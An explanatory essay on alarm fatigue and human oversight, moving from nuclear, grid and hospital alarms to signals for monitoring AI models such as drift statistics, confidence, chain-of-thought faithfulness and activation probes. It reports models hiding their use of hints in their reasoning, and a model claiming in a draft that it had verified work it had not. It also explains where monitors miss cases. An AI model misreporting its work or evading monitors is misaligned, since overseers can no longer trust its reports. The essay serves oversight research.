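Eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, a relief valve also stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The water level in the pressurizer rose while the pressure fell, as later happened at Three Mile Island. Like the operators there, those at Davis-Besse interfered with the emergency water supply, apparently because they trusted the level reading. But about 20 minutes after the valve stuck, they closed a block valve in the same line, which stopped the leak. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island reports no serious consequences.

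The operators at Davis-Besse made the same early mistake as those at Three Mile Island, so better judgement doesn't fully explain their success. Their reactor was running at only 9% of full power, which left less heat to remove from the core and gave them more time to correct themselves. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote afterwards that at full power, the same event would quite possibly have uncovered the core. The Davis-Besse operators also had a block valve, a simple remedy that worked without repairing the stuck valve. The operators at Three Mile Island had one too, but closed it only after more than two hours.

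The manufacturer and the US nuclear regulator both investigated the near miss at Davis-Besse, but neither told other plants what operators should do if it happened again.

During the 2003 blackout, AEP's operators saw the Star–South Canton line disconnect at 14:27 and phoned FirstEnergy within five minutes. Working alarms helped them, as did AEP's own instruments at its end of the line, which FirstEnergy's computer failure didn't affect. AEP also sent a technician to the substation, who confirmed the event. But only FirstEnergy could have cut demand in its own area, and its operators didn't believe the call. AEP's staff had doubts too, and at 15:20 they decided to treat some of their own equipment's records of the event as a "fluke".

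### The faults nobody investigates

Accident reports cannot show how often operators fail, because investigators select only cases that ended in accidents. Suppose 1,000 dangerous faults occur at a group of plants. Operators catch 950, and the other 50 become accidents. An investigator who studies those 50 will find a failed intervention every time, although operators succeeded in 95% of all cases.

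The same problem makes it hard to blame a particular display. Suppose the control room had an ambiguous warning light in 40 of the 50 accidents. This looks damning, but it depends on how many of all 1,000 faults happened in control rooms with such a light:

| | If 800 faults happened with the light | If 200 faults happened with the light |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents with the light | 40 of 800 (5%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
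| Accidents without it | 10 of 200 (5%) | 10 of 800 (1.25%) |

In the middle column the light makes no difference, and in the right-hand column accidents are 16 times as likely with the light. Both cases would produce the same 50 accident reports. To tell them apart, someone would have to record the faults that operators caught, which few organisations do systematically. Davis-Besse is useful because it is a record of a fault that operators caught, but it is one event at a different power level.

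An accident report can still show that a kind of failure is possible. Three Mile Island showed that trained operators can misread a stuck valve for two hours. A few such cases are enough to reveal a gap in a safety plan, but measuring the size of the gap takes many more.

### What looks obvious afterwards

Knowing how an accident ended changes how people judge the evidence that came before it. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, Baruch Fischhoff (1975) asked people to read about unfamiliar events and estimate how likely each of several outcomes had been. Those told that a particular outcome had happened rated it as more likely than those told nothing did, and they were largely unaware that knowing the outcome had influenced them.

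Investigators know in hindsight which reading mattered, but operators have to pick it out from all the others at the time. At Three Mile Island, a hot pipe behind the relief valve should have revealed the leak, but the operators were used to high temperatures there because a valve had been leaking for weeks. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island records a shift supervisor's testimony that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. With so many alarms always on, a lit alarm was weak evidence of an emergency.

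It is therefore fairer to ask how often the same reading had been harmless before. In Ohio, it is not unusual for trees to touch power lines in summer, and a line that disconnects and reconnects within seconds usually needs no emergency response. Dispatchers called the voltages that day low but consistent with the past. Investigators needed detailed simulations to establish that the loss of one power station early in the afternoon had mattered so much.

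Summaries also tend to make successful intervention look easier than it was. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, the final report found that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area. This would have required the operators on duty to understand the situation in time, but they did not understand it until about 15:45, when disconnecting the area might no longer have worked.

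Investigators must also choose how far back to trace the causes. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) explicitly rejected "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and pointed instead to decisions by people and organisations. NERC is responsible for the reliability of the North American grid and wants to prevent the next blackout, so it makes sense to focus on the decision to run a control room without a check on its alarms. This focus is less useful for judging whether a typical operator could have coped with the display as it was.

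Warnings written before an accident are less likely to reflect hindsight. The firm that designed the Three Mile Island plant recognised at the design stage that too many alarms would be dangerous, but never resolved the problem. An operator there complained about the control room after an incident in April 1978, and an engineer at another utility analysed the combination of rising level and falling pressure more than a year before the accident. But investigators look for such warnings mainly after accidents, and plants that never had an accident may have just as many in their files.

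## Alarm counts from hospitals, plants and security teams

Alarm logs, unlike accident reports, cover ordinary days, so researchers can use them to measure how many alarms people get and how few need a response.

### Two and a half million alarms in a month

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) counted every alarm from the bedside monitors in a San Francisco hospital's five adult intensive care units over 31 days. The monitors track signs such as heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and oxygen level. They produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day. A nurse with two patients would hear about 16 an hour from their monitors alone.

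Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false. Two of them separately judged a sample of 300 alarms and agreed 95% of the time. One patient with a weak heart signal accounted for 45% of all the alarms, but even if every one of those was false, about 80% of the other alarms were false too.

Even a true alarm may not need a response. The monitors raised 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal heart rhythm. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, 168 of these alarms were true. Only 12 episodes lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. A nurse who ignored every ventricular tachycardia alarm would nearly always be right, but would miss those 12 episodes.

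The monitors don't seem to have missed emergencies. All 17 patients whose heart or breathing stopped had set off several alarms first. The problem was low positive predictive value, which the base-rate calculation predicts for rare harms. Unsuitable settings made it worse. One patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats per minute, and the alarm limit was 130. That limit and repeated alarms for a rhythm problem staff already knew about produced 211 alarms an hour for six days. The nurse could have raised the limit and silenced the repeats, but didn't.

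### Do nurses slow down?

Drew and colleagues counted alarms without observing how nurses responded, so their study can't show whether the nurses were fatigued. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues recorded 210 hours of video of 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital and matched it to the monitors' records. They classed an alarm as actionable if it led to treatment or a consultation, or should have. Only 13% of alarms about patients' conditions were actionable in intensive care, and 1% on a general ward.

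The researchers then looked at potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. They measured how long the nurse took to enter or look in, and counted the patient's non-actionable alarms over the previous two hours.

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
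|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

In intensive care, nurses' typical and slowest responses both became slower after more non-actionable alarms, although the bottom row covers only 27 alarms. On the ward, the typical response time hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower.

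This design is more informative about fatigue than an alarm count because it links each response to the alarms that came before it. The count in San Francisco could have been the same even if nurses had answered as quickly after eighty useless alarms as after none, but the rows of this table would then not differ.

Workload could also explain the pattern, because a very sick child sets off more alarms and takes up more of the nurse's time, and the sample was too small to adjust for this. A nurse may also have learned that a particular child keeps kicking a sensor loose, in which case responding slowly is reasonable. Paine, Goel and colleagues, in *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, found only one other study that compared alarm exposure with response time. Nurses on an adult ward took 58 seconds to respond to the patients with the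 most alarms and 45 seconds for those with the fewest, but the number of false alarms made no clear difference. This result is at least as consistent with workload as with fatigue.

Bonafide's group later filmed 38 nurses and 100 children for 551 hours. According to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, nurses took seven minutes on average to respond to alarms, but less than one minute when the alarm was actionable. They responded faster when they had only one patient and a little more slowly with each hour of their shift. The hospital does not list earlier non-actionable alarms among the main factors affecting response time.

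The hospital concludes that the nurses were good at predicting which alarms would matter. If so, a slow average response is less worrying. But nurses know their patients and can often guess what set off an alarm. An operator who gets an alert about one of forty agents may know far less about what caused it.

### How many alarms a plant operator can handle

Process plants, such as refineries and chemical works, have had guidance on alarm rates since 1999, when the industry association EEMUA published EEMUA 191. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, traces this guidance to a growing recognition in the late 1990s that alarm systems had to fit human limits. The American standard ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682 followed.

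According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, all three documents put the most that an operator can manage over the long term at about 12 new alarms an hour. The magazine attributes such targets largely to the practical experience of the companies on the committees. The figure is therefore an informed judgement, and there is no reason to expect performance to collapse just above it.

That judgement is at least plausible. At 12 alarms an hour, an operator stays under the 70% workload limit from drone-operator research only if each alarm takes less than 3.5 minutes and she has little other work. Control rooms have often been much busier. In a survey that Britain's safety regulator published in 2000, the average was about 5 alarms every ten minutes, or 30 an hour, which leaves 1.4 minutes for each under the same limit. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational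 awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) warns that meeting EEMUA's recommendations may mean removing nine alarms in ten.

Averages also hide bursts. A plant with 288 alarms in one hour and none for the rest of the day would still average 12 an hour, so the guidance sets a separate limit for alarm floods. IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, gives the example of a flood that starts at more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The Milford Haven operators received alarms at about 25 times that starting rate.

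### Security analysts and harmless alerts

Many companies have a security operations centre, a team that watches their computers and networks for attacks. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in such centres and interviewed 21. They confirmed that false positives were very common, but attributed most of them to "benign triggers", where the software correctly detects something suspicious that has a legitimate explanation, such as an administrator testing the company's own passwords.

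A more accurate detector won't remove benign triggers, because the existing one already detects the behaviour correctly. To recognise them as harmless, the analyst needs context, such as a list of planned tests. The study recorded practitioners' views and didn't count alerts, so the 99% in its title is not a measured rate. Counts are hard to get because companies treat their security logs as sensitive.

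Researchers disagree about how much harm these alerts do. Later researchers cite *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019), another study based on interviews with people in security centres, as arguing that false positives don't significantly affect a centre's work. The study also found that managers and analysts disagreed about problems in their centres, so their views of the harm may differ too.

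In a small field study, *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), 12 staff at a security centre decided what to do about alarms and explained why. They made the correct decision 83% of the time but rarely justified it correctly. If 83% of a centre's alarms were harmless, someone who dismissed every one would be right just as often. Experienced people can recognise a pattern without being able to explain it, so a poor explanation doesn't prove that the decision was a guess, but it leaves doubt about whether they would recognise an unfamiliar attack.

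### Removing alarms that need no response

Plants reduce their alarms through a review called alarm rationalisation. It starts from the principle, which IChemE includes in its definition, that an alarm indicates a problem requiring the operator to act. Take a plant where a pump cools a reactor and a spare pump stands by:

1. Define a response to every alarm. For "cooling pump stopped", the operator must start the spare pump within ten minutes or the reactor will overheat.
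2. Delete alarms that have no response. "Spare pump running" is useful information, but it belongs on a display or in a log.
3. Set priorities according to how bad the consequences are and how soon they will happen. The stopped pump comes before a storage tank that will be full in three hours.
4. Suppress consequential alarms. A stopped pump also causes low flow and low pressure, so the system should show one alarm instead of three.
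5. Add delays. If the flow often dips for two seconds and recovers, the alarm can wait five seconds before sounding.

Most of these steps can hide something important. If the system suppresses a low-flow alarm because the pump has stopped, that alarm can't warn the operator about a blocked pipe. Operators may also use minor alarms to follow what the plant is doing, and the Energy Institute notes that companies struggle to maintain situation awareness while cutting alarms.

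In the San Francisco data, waiting ten seconds before sounding a ventricular tachycardia alarm would have removed 85% of the true alarms, nearly all of which needed no treatment. Waiting 30 seconds would have removed even more, but every episode that lasted that long was a cardiac arrest.

### Fewer alarms, but better outcomes?

Paine and colleagues found eight studies of ways to reduce hospital alarms, only five of which measured safety. In one randomised trial, staff in a recovery room set the alarm for low blood oxygen at 85% instead of the usual 90%. This cut alarms by 61%, but the share of patients whose oxygen stayed low for more than a minute rose from 2% to 6%, which a count of alarms alone would not have shown.

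Other reductions appear to have been safer. One children's ward made several changes, including setting different alarm limits, delaying alarms and ending monitoring sooner for patients who no longer needed it. Alarms fell from 180 to 40 per patient per day, and the researchers reported no missed emergencies. Philips' *Time series evaluation of improvement interventions to reduce alarm notifications* (2026) summarises a similar project at a children's hospital, where notifications fell from 71 to 22 per monitored bed per day with no change in emergency calls or transfers to intensive care. Philips sells monitors, so it has an interest in such results.

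A finding of no change is also weak evidence when emergencies are rare. If 50 patients deteriorate during a study and staff miss none of them, the true miss rate could still be nearly 6%.

In one study that Paine and colleagues describe, a hospital ward started monitoring every patient's oxygen level, with wide alarm limits and delays that kept alarms to about four per patient per day. Emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges, and transfers to intensive care roughly halved. Because the ward also expanded its monitoring, the study doesn't show that removing alarms helped, but it suggests that people can intervene effectively when an alarm system rarely interrupts them.

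Fewer alarms don't necessarily bring faster responses. In *Perceptually Discriminating the Highest Priority Alarms Reduces Response Time*, Hansen, Patterson and colleagues (2021) studied two changes at four hospitals, using data from 15 months before and 25 months after. The hospitals gave emergency alarms, which staff trigger themselves, a distinctive spoken message. They also delayed some automatic alarms by 20 seconds, which cut automatic alarms by 25%.

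Nurses answered emergency alarms faster at every hospital. The largest improvement was at the cardiac hospital, where response time fell from 127 to 52 seconds. But nurses answered automatic heart alarms more slowly than before. If alarm fatigue depended only on the number of alarms, those responses should have got faster too. The study had no comparison group, so something else may have slowed those responses, but the result suggests that making urgent alarms distinctive works better than only reducing the number of other alarms.

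How well staff respond matters as well as how fast. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* counted a response as effective if the nurse checked the alarm, interpreted the signs, and then dealt with the cause or told a doctor. After intensive care units introduced a manual on handling alarms, the share of effective responses rose from 39% to 47%. More than half of the alarms were still answered late, ignored, or silenced without investigation.

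The benchmarks for plants measure alarm rates, and a lower rate doesn't prove that operators prevent more accidents. Serious accidents are so rare that a before-and-after comparison at a single plant could take decades.

### "Input drift above threshold"

AI monitoring systems often raise an alert for input drift, which means that the data going into a model has started to differ from the data it was trained on. Suppose a bank uses a model to approve small loans, and the operator's screen shows "input drift above threshold". An advertising campaign may have attracted younger applicants, in which case the operator might not need to do anything. An update to the application form may have started recording income in cents instead of euros, in which case she should stop approvals at once. Or a recession may have changed who applies for loans, in which case developers will need several weeks to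 retrain the model.

The alert is the same in all three cases, so nobody can define a single response to it. One might object that "investigate" is a response. But then almost any message would qualify as an alarm, and the operator still wouldn't know where to look or how soon. A more specific alert can pass the test:

| | "Input drift above threshold" | "Median income is 100 times yesterday's" |
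|---|---|---|
| Likely cause | Campaign, data fault or recession | The form records the wrong unit |
| Operator's response | Unclear | Pause approvals and check the latest change to the form |
| Time available | Anything from minutes to months | Until 17:00, when the bank pays out the day's loans |
| If she does nothing | Possibly no harm | People get loans they can't repay |

The general drift measure can still go into a weekly report for the developers, who have time to work out what it means. The specific alert is worth interrupting an operator for, as long as she has the authority to pause approvals.

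The other steps of rationalisation apply too. The wrong unit might set off alerts about debt levels and approval rates, which the system should suppress. A delay would prevent alarms over a few odd applications, but it leaves the operator less time to respond. If the system waits for 50 applications and 100 arrive each hour, a fault that starts at 16:40 won't raise an alarm until 17:10, after the bank has paid out the loans. The bank could avoid this by automatically holding payments after any change to the form until 50 new applications have come in.

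## Tests of whether displayed signals track what an AI model is doing

An operator who supervises an AI model wants to know whether its answers are right and whether it is about to do harm. No sensor measures either, so her dashboard can only show signals that may correlate with errors or impending harm. By contrast, a thermometer in a reactor's cooling system measures a known quantity, and engineers can check it against a second thermometer.

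A displayed signal can fail to help an operator in three ways, each with a different remedy. If the signal stays the same when the model's behaviour changes, the dashboard has to measure something else. If the signal changes but the operator misreads it, a clearer display or training may help. If the operator reads it correctly but still doesn't know what to do, the operator needs a procedure or a new control.

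### Speed, errors and user ratings

A service's latency (the time it takes to answer a request) and error rate are good indicators of whether it is running. If both double just after a software release, the operator has a good reason to go back to the previous version. But as in the example of the forty agents, the operator can learn little from either figure about the quality of the work.

User ratings track what a model is doing more closely, but few people give them. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers a day, users rate 2% of them, and 20 ratings a day are normally bad. A new fault spoils 1% of answers. Even if every affected user notices, the fault adds only two bad ratings a day. The number of bad ratings already varies by about five from day to day, so the increase would take about seven weeks to stand out by three standard deviations.

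Users also can't give a lower rating for an error they haven't noticed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to report that it had computed and verified an equation when it had not. This was discovered when somebody challenged the claim. A user who trusted the draft might well have rated it highly.

### Drift without errors, and errors without drift

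Drift statistics compare a model's current data with data from an earlier period. A common one is the population stability index, or PSI. Analysts divide cases into groups and compare each group's earlier share, *p*, with its current share, *q*:

PSI = Σ (*q* − *p*) ln(*q*/*p*).

The index is zero if no share has changed, and a common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.25 as a large shift.

In the earlier loan example, an advertising campaign attracted younger applicants. Suppose it raises the share of applicants under 40 from 50% to 80%. The index is then

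0.3 × ln(0.8/0.5) − 0.3 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.14 + 0.27 ≈ 0.42,

which is far above the threshold. But if the model is right about 90% of applicants in both age groups, it is still right about 90% overall. The alert is true and nothing is wrong.

The reverse can happen when interest rates rise. The same kinds of people apply and give the same kinds of answers, but fewer of them can now afford the repayments. The share of approved applicants who repay falls from 95% to 80%. The index stays at zero because the applications haven't changed. The model's decisions depend only on the applications, so the approval rate stays the same and a drift statistic on the model's outputs would also be zero. The bank finds out months later, when borrowers stop paying.

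*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) tested ways to detect when an update to a language model has impaired a monitor that flags harmful prompts. A general check for shifts in the data detected most of the damaging updates but raised false alarms for about half of the harmless ones. Directly estimating how often the monitor flagged prompts known to be harmless also detected most of the damaging updates.

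It therefore seems better to measure the quantity that matters, or something close to it, where possible. The bank can't observe defaults in advance, but it could track missed first payments, which it learns about much sooner.

### Confidence that matches accuracy

Some dashboards show how confident a model is in each answer. Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that the model is right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. To measure calibration error, researchers often group answers by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighting each group by its number of answers.

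Calibration alone doesn't make confidence useful. Two invented models each give 200 answers and get 160 right:

| | Confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 200 | 160 | 0 points |
| Model B | 99% | 100 | 95 | 4 points |
| | 90% | 100 | 65 | 25 points |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, while model B is overconfident by 14.5 points on average. But an operator with time to check 100 answers should prefer B. She would find 35 of the 40 errors by checking B's less confident answers, but only 20 on average by checking any 100 of A's. Developers could also correct B's overconfidence by relabelling its confidence levels, but relabelling A's would not help her choose which answers to check.

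B's confidence is better than A's at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Researchers often measure this with the AUROC, which shows how well a score separates two kinds of cases. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.73.

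A model's confidence in its output helps detect hallucinations, which are false statements that the model presents as facts. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that confidence detected hallucinations about as well as, or better than, readings from inside the model in every model tested with more than 410 million parameters. Today's leading models are far larger than that.

An accurate confidence score can still be of little use to an operator. If an agent is 95% confident about each of 1,000 deletions and perfectly calibrated, about 50 deletions will be wrong, and the scores won't show the operator which ones. A model can also lose its calibration when conditions change. For example, a loan model that was right 95% of the time when it displayed 95% confidence might be right only 80% of the time after interest rates rise.

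### What a model's reasoning leaves out

Chain of thought looks like the most informative signal because an operator can simply read it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, tested how much it leaves out:

1. They asked a model a multiple-choice question.
2. They asked it again with a hint that pointed to a particular answer, such as a note about what an expert believes.
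3. If the model switched to that answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When training led models to exploit hints more often to earn rewards, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young ran a similar test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions. An AI judge reviewed 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. Each model mentioned the hint in between 39.7% and 89.9% of its cases, and a model's size did little to predict its rate. Models were least likely to mention hints about what they had supposedly answered before (35.5%) and most likely to mention hints supposedly taken from a stolen answer key (79.4%).

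These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier result. Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement may explain the difference. For hints that quoted an expert, two ways of judging the same reasoning gave acknowledgement rates of 97.3% and 53.9%. Some models may also have switched to the hinted answer by chance, in which case there was no influence to mention. A single "faithfulness" score on a dashboard would therefore deserve little trust.

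Another problem is that many screens show only the final answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), models acknowledged the hint only in their reasoning in 55.4% of 10,506 cases, and did not acknowledge it at all in 11.8%. An operator who saw only the answers would miss most of the acknowledgements.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning which leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because text can't describe everything that happens inside a network. To test this, they had three small models answer the same question many times. When the hint quoted a professor, one model had about a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. With less conversational hints, such as an answer hidden in the question's metadata, extra attempts made little difference.

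The objection is a good argument against calling the reasoning false, but it is less reassuring for an operator, who usually reads one trace per task. If each trace independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would be about 89% (1 − 0.87¹⁶), but an operator who read only one trace would still miss the hint 87% of the time.

### Whether reasoning predicts behaviour

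An agent's reasoning can be useful to an operator without mentioning every influence on the agent, if it reveals what the agent is about to do. Monitorability is how well a monitor can infer specific facts about a model's behaviour from its reasoning. OpenAI measures it by having another AI model read the reasoning and decide, for example, whether a coding agent has destroyed changes it should have left alone. The score reflects both how many bad cases the monitor catches and how many harmless cases it clears, so a monitor can't score well by flagging everything.

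In July 2026, OpenAI reported that monitors with access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning did much better than monitors with access only to its actions and final outputs. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. On average, Sol was about as monitorable as its predecessor, GPT-5.5, though it was more monitorable on some tests and less on others. Sol described planned deletions more explicitly, which made destructive actions easier to detect. In some impossible coding tasks, its reasoning looked harmless, but its final answer presented unverified work as finished. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed this, so operators need access to both the reasoning and the final answer.

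Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, asked whether a person could follow a model's written reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the same answer. They found high monitorability in several leading models. But an AI model did the rating too, so these results show that the information is in the text, not that a tired operator would find it. Monitorability can also change between models. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (September 2026) that it was lower in GPT-6 Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol.

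Even a highly monitorable model can make mistakes that its reasoning doesn't reveal. If the cleanup agent in the first example mistakes two different customers for duplicates, its reasoning will describe them as duplicates. The operator can spot an intention to delete the wrong records, but she can spot this mistake only if the trace also contains evidence that the customers are different, such as two different birthdays.

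### How people read reasoning text

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people could tell which steps in a model's reasoning influenced later ones. They took reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 on simple maths problems, removed one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the removed sentence had influenced it.

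Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions each. For every question, they read a model's reasoning up to a marked sentence and chose which one of four earlier sentences had influenced it. They also saw how the marked sentence would begin without that influence. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody got more than 48% right. Spending longer on a question didn't help, and neither did a scientific background. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only about 40% of the time.

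People did better with DeepSeek-R1 (38%) than with Qwen-3 (21%), so readability differs between models. The participants were not trained operators, and the study covered only school maths.

A bigger problem is that it is unclear what the test measures. In one problem, a man runs 60-metre sprints, and the marked sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." A reader might reasonably choose the earlier sentence that gives the distance, but removing that sentence changed nothing, presumably because the original problem also contains the distance.

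People were poor at predicting how a missing sentence would change the text, so an operator who reads a trace to find out why an agent went wrong may settle on a convincing but false cause. A colleague who agrees with her may be making the same mistake. The result doesn't show that people can't understand a plan, and it is much weaker evidence about whether the operator would notice "delete all 4,000 records" in the trace. Experiments on finding agents' errors test that more directly.

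### How a probe becomes an indicator

Instead of relying on text, engineers can look at activations, the numbers that a network computes internally as it processes each token (a word or part of a word). A probe is a small classifier that turns activations into a score. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In outline:

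1. Experts label example prompts as harmful or harmless.
2. Engineers run the model on each prompt and record the activations at a layer near the middle of the network.
3. They train the probe to give harmful prompts higher scores.
4. They choose a threshold on other labelled prompts.
5. In use, the probe flags any prompt that scores above the threshold.

The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each token's activations, *x*, by learned weights, *w*, and averages the results over all *n* tokens:

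score = (1/*n*) Σ *w*·*x* + *b*,

where *b* is a learned constant. A dashboard could show this score as a gauge or the flag as a warning light. The threshold depends on values as well as data. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

They compared various probes with language models that read the prompt and classified it:

| | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
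|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Short attack requests missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attack requests in very long inputs missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |

The linear probe did fairly well on short prompts but was almost useless on long ones, which it had not seen in training. An operator could not have detected this failure from the probe's score. The selected probe largely fixed the problem by scoring short sections of text separately and keeping the highest score, and it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models.

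These findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini, although the deployed versions may have different error rates. OpenAI also runs classifiers on the activations of two models in the same family, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra.

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.7% is high if a person has to review every flag, since it would produce about 700 false alarms a day in the earlier base-rate example. Kramár and colleagues found that a language model could reduce errors further by reviewing only the prompts the probe was unsure about, which were about 8% of the total.

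### A good score and no detections

Researchers often summarise probes by their AUROC, which can hide poor performance at the threshold an operator would use. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports two monitors with AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935. At thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate, they caught only 64% and 72% of the cases they were meant to detect. Another monitor, with an AUROC of 0.922, caught none of 38 cases.

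A monitor can have a high AUROC and still catch no harmful runs at a 5% false-positive rate. Suppose six out of 100 harmless runs score higher than every harmful run, and the other 94 score lower than every harmful run. The AUROC is 0.94, but a threshold that flags 5% of harmless runs flags five of those six and no harmful runs. The paper's result rests on few cases, and the paper labels the evidence insufficient.

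Thresholds set on one group of cases may not work on another. On the same benchmark, thresholds intended to flag 10% of harmless cases flagged 18.7% to 20% of them. On another benchmark, the researchers had only 23 harmless examples and concluded that these were too few to set a threshold that would keep false alarms within even a 10% limit. Even if none of the 23 set off an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 12%.

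False alarms also add up when a monitor checks every step. If the false alarm rate is 1% per step and errors are independent, a harmless task with 50 steps has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm.

Test sets are often too small because harmful cases are rare. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) addresses this shortage in training data, but it tested its probes on sets that were half positive examples, so its results have the same limitation as the misuse benchmarks discussed earlier.

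Probes also need recalibrating, as plant sensors do. According to *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, harmless updates to a model changed the false-alarm rate at the old threshold but hardly changed the AUROC. Resetting the threshold using known harmless prompts fixed this. If alarms rise suddenly after an update, an operator should suspect the monitor as well as the model, though she may not think to check either if alarms fall.

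### Representations a model can put into words

A probe can look only for something that its designers thought of. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a more open-ended method, the Jacobian lens, which turns activations into a short list of words. It measures how a small change in a layer's activations would, on average, affect the words that the model produces now or later. The average, taken over 1,000 prompts, is a matrix *J* for each layer. For new activations *h*, the scores for all tokens are

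softmax(*W* norm(*J h*)),

where *W* is the model's own conversion from its final layer to tokens, norm rescales the numbers and softmax turns them into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are what these activations tend to make the model produce across many contexts, even if it doesn't produce them this time.

For example, when a Claude model counted to five, the lens showed the words "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In a model the researchers had trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick".

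Gurnee and colleagues conclude that a model can report and reason with only a small part of its internal representations, while a much larger amount of its processing is unavailable for either. When they suppressed the reportable part, the model could still write fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. This suggests that monitoring may work better for elaborate plans, which probably depend on the part that people can read, than for simple errors. For example, an agent might mistakenly match two similar names through automatic processing that never appears in its reasoning or in the lens.

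The paper reports that the lens covers only single-token concepts, although extensions can handle some longer ones, and that it produces mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. The words also need interpretation, since "trick" might appear when an agent is writing about a card game. Before an operator could rely on such a list, researchers would have to turn it into an indicator with known rates of misses and false alarms. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) took a step towards this by training a classifier on similar readings to detect unfaithful reasoning.

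### When a correct reading suggests no action

A signal can be accurate and clear without showing the operator how to fix the problem. In *Detection Without Correction*, probes could detect signs of a coming hallucination, but changing the model's activations to prevent it failed in all seven models tested. The warning could still be useful for withholding the answer or looking up the facts first.

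The table shows what an operator could do with some correct readings, and what she would need in order to do it.

| Correct reading | Useful response | What the response requires |
|---|---|---|
| Errors doubled after the 14:00 release | Restore the previous version | A previous version that works |
| PSI for applicants' ages is 0.42 | Check accuracy in each age group | Known outcomes, which may take months |
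| The model is 55% confident in this diagnosis | Ask a doctor to make the diagnosis | A doctor with time to do it |
| The agent plans to delete 4,000 records | Pause it and check a sample | A pause before the deletion starts |
| A "deception" probe reads 0.8 | Unclear | A threshold, a tested meaning and a procedure |

Some readings, like the bank's weekly drift report, should go to someone else. In a hospital example by Gaube and colleagues, clinical safety officers monitor drift while a senior radiologist handles diagnostic errors.

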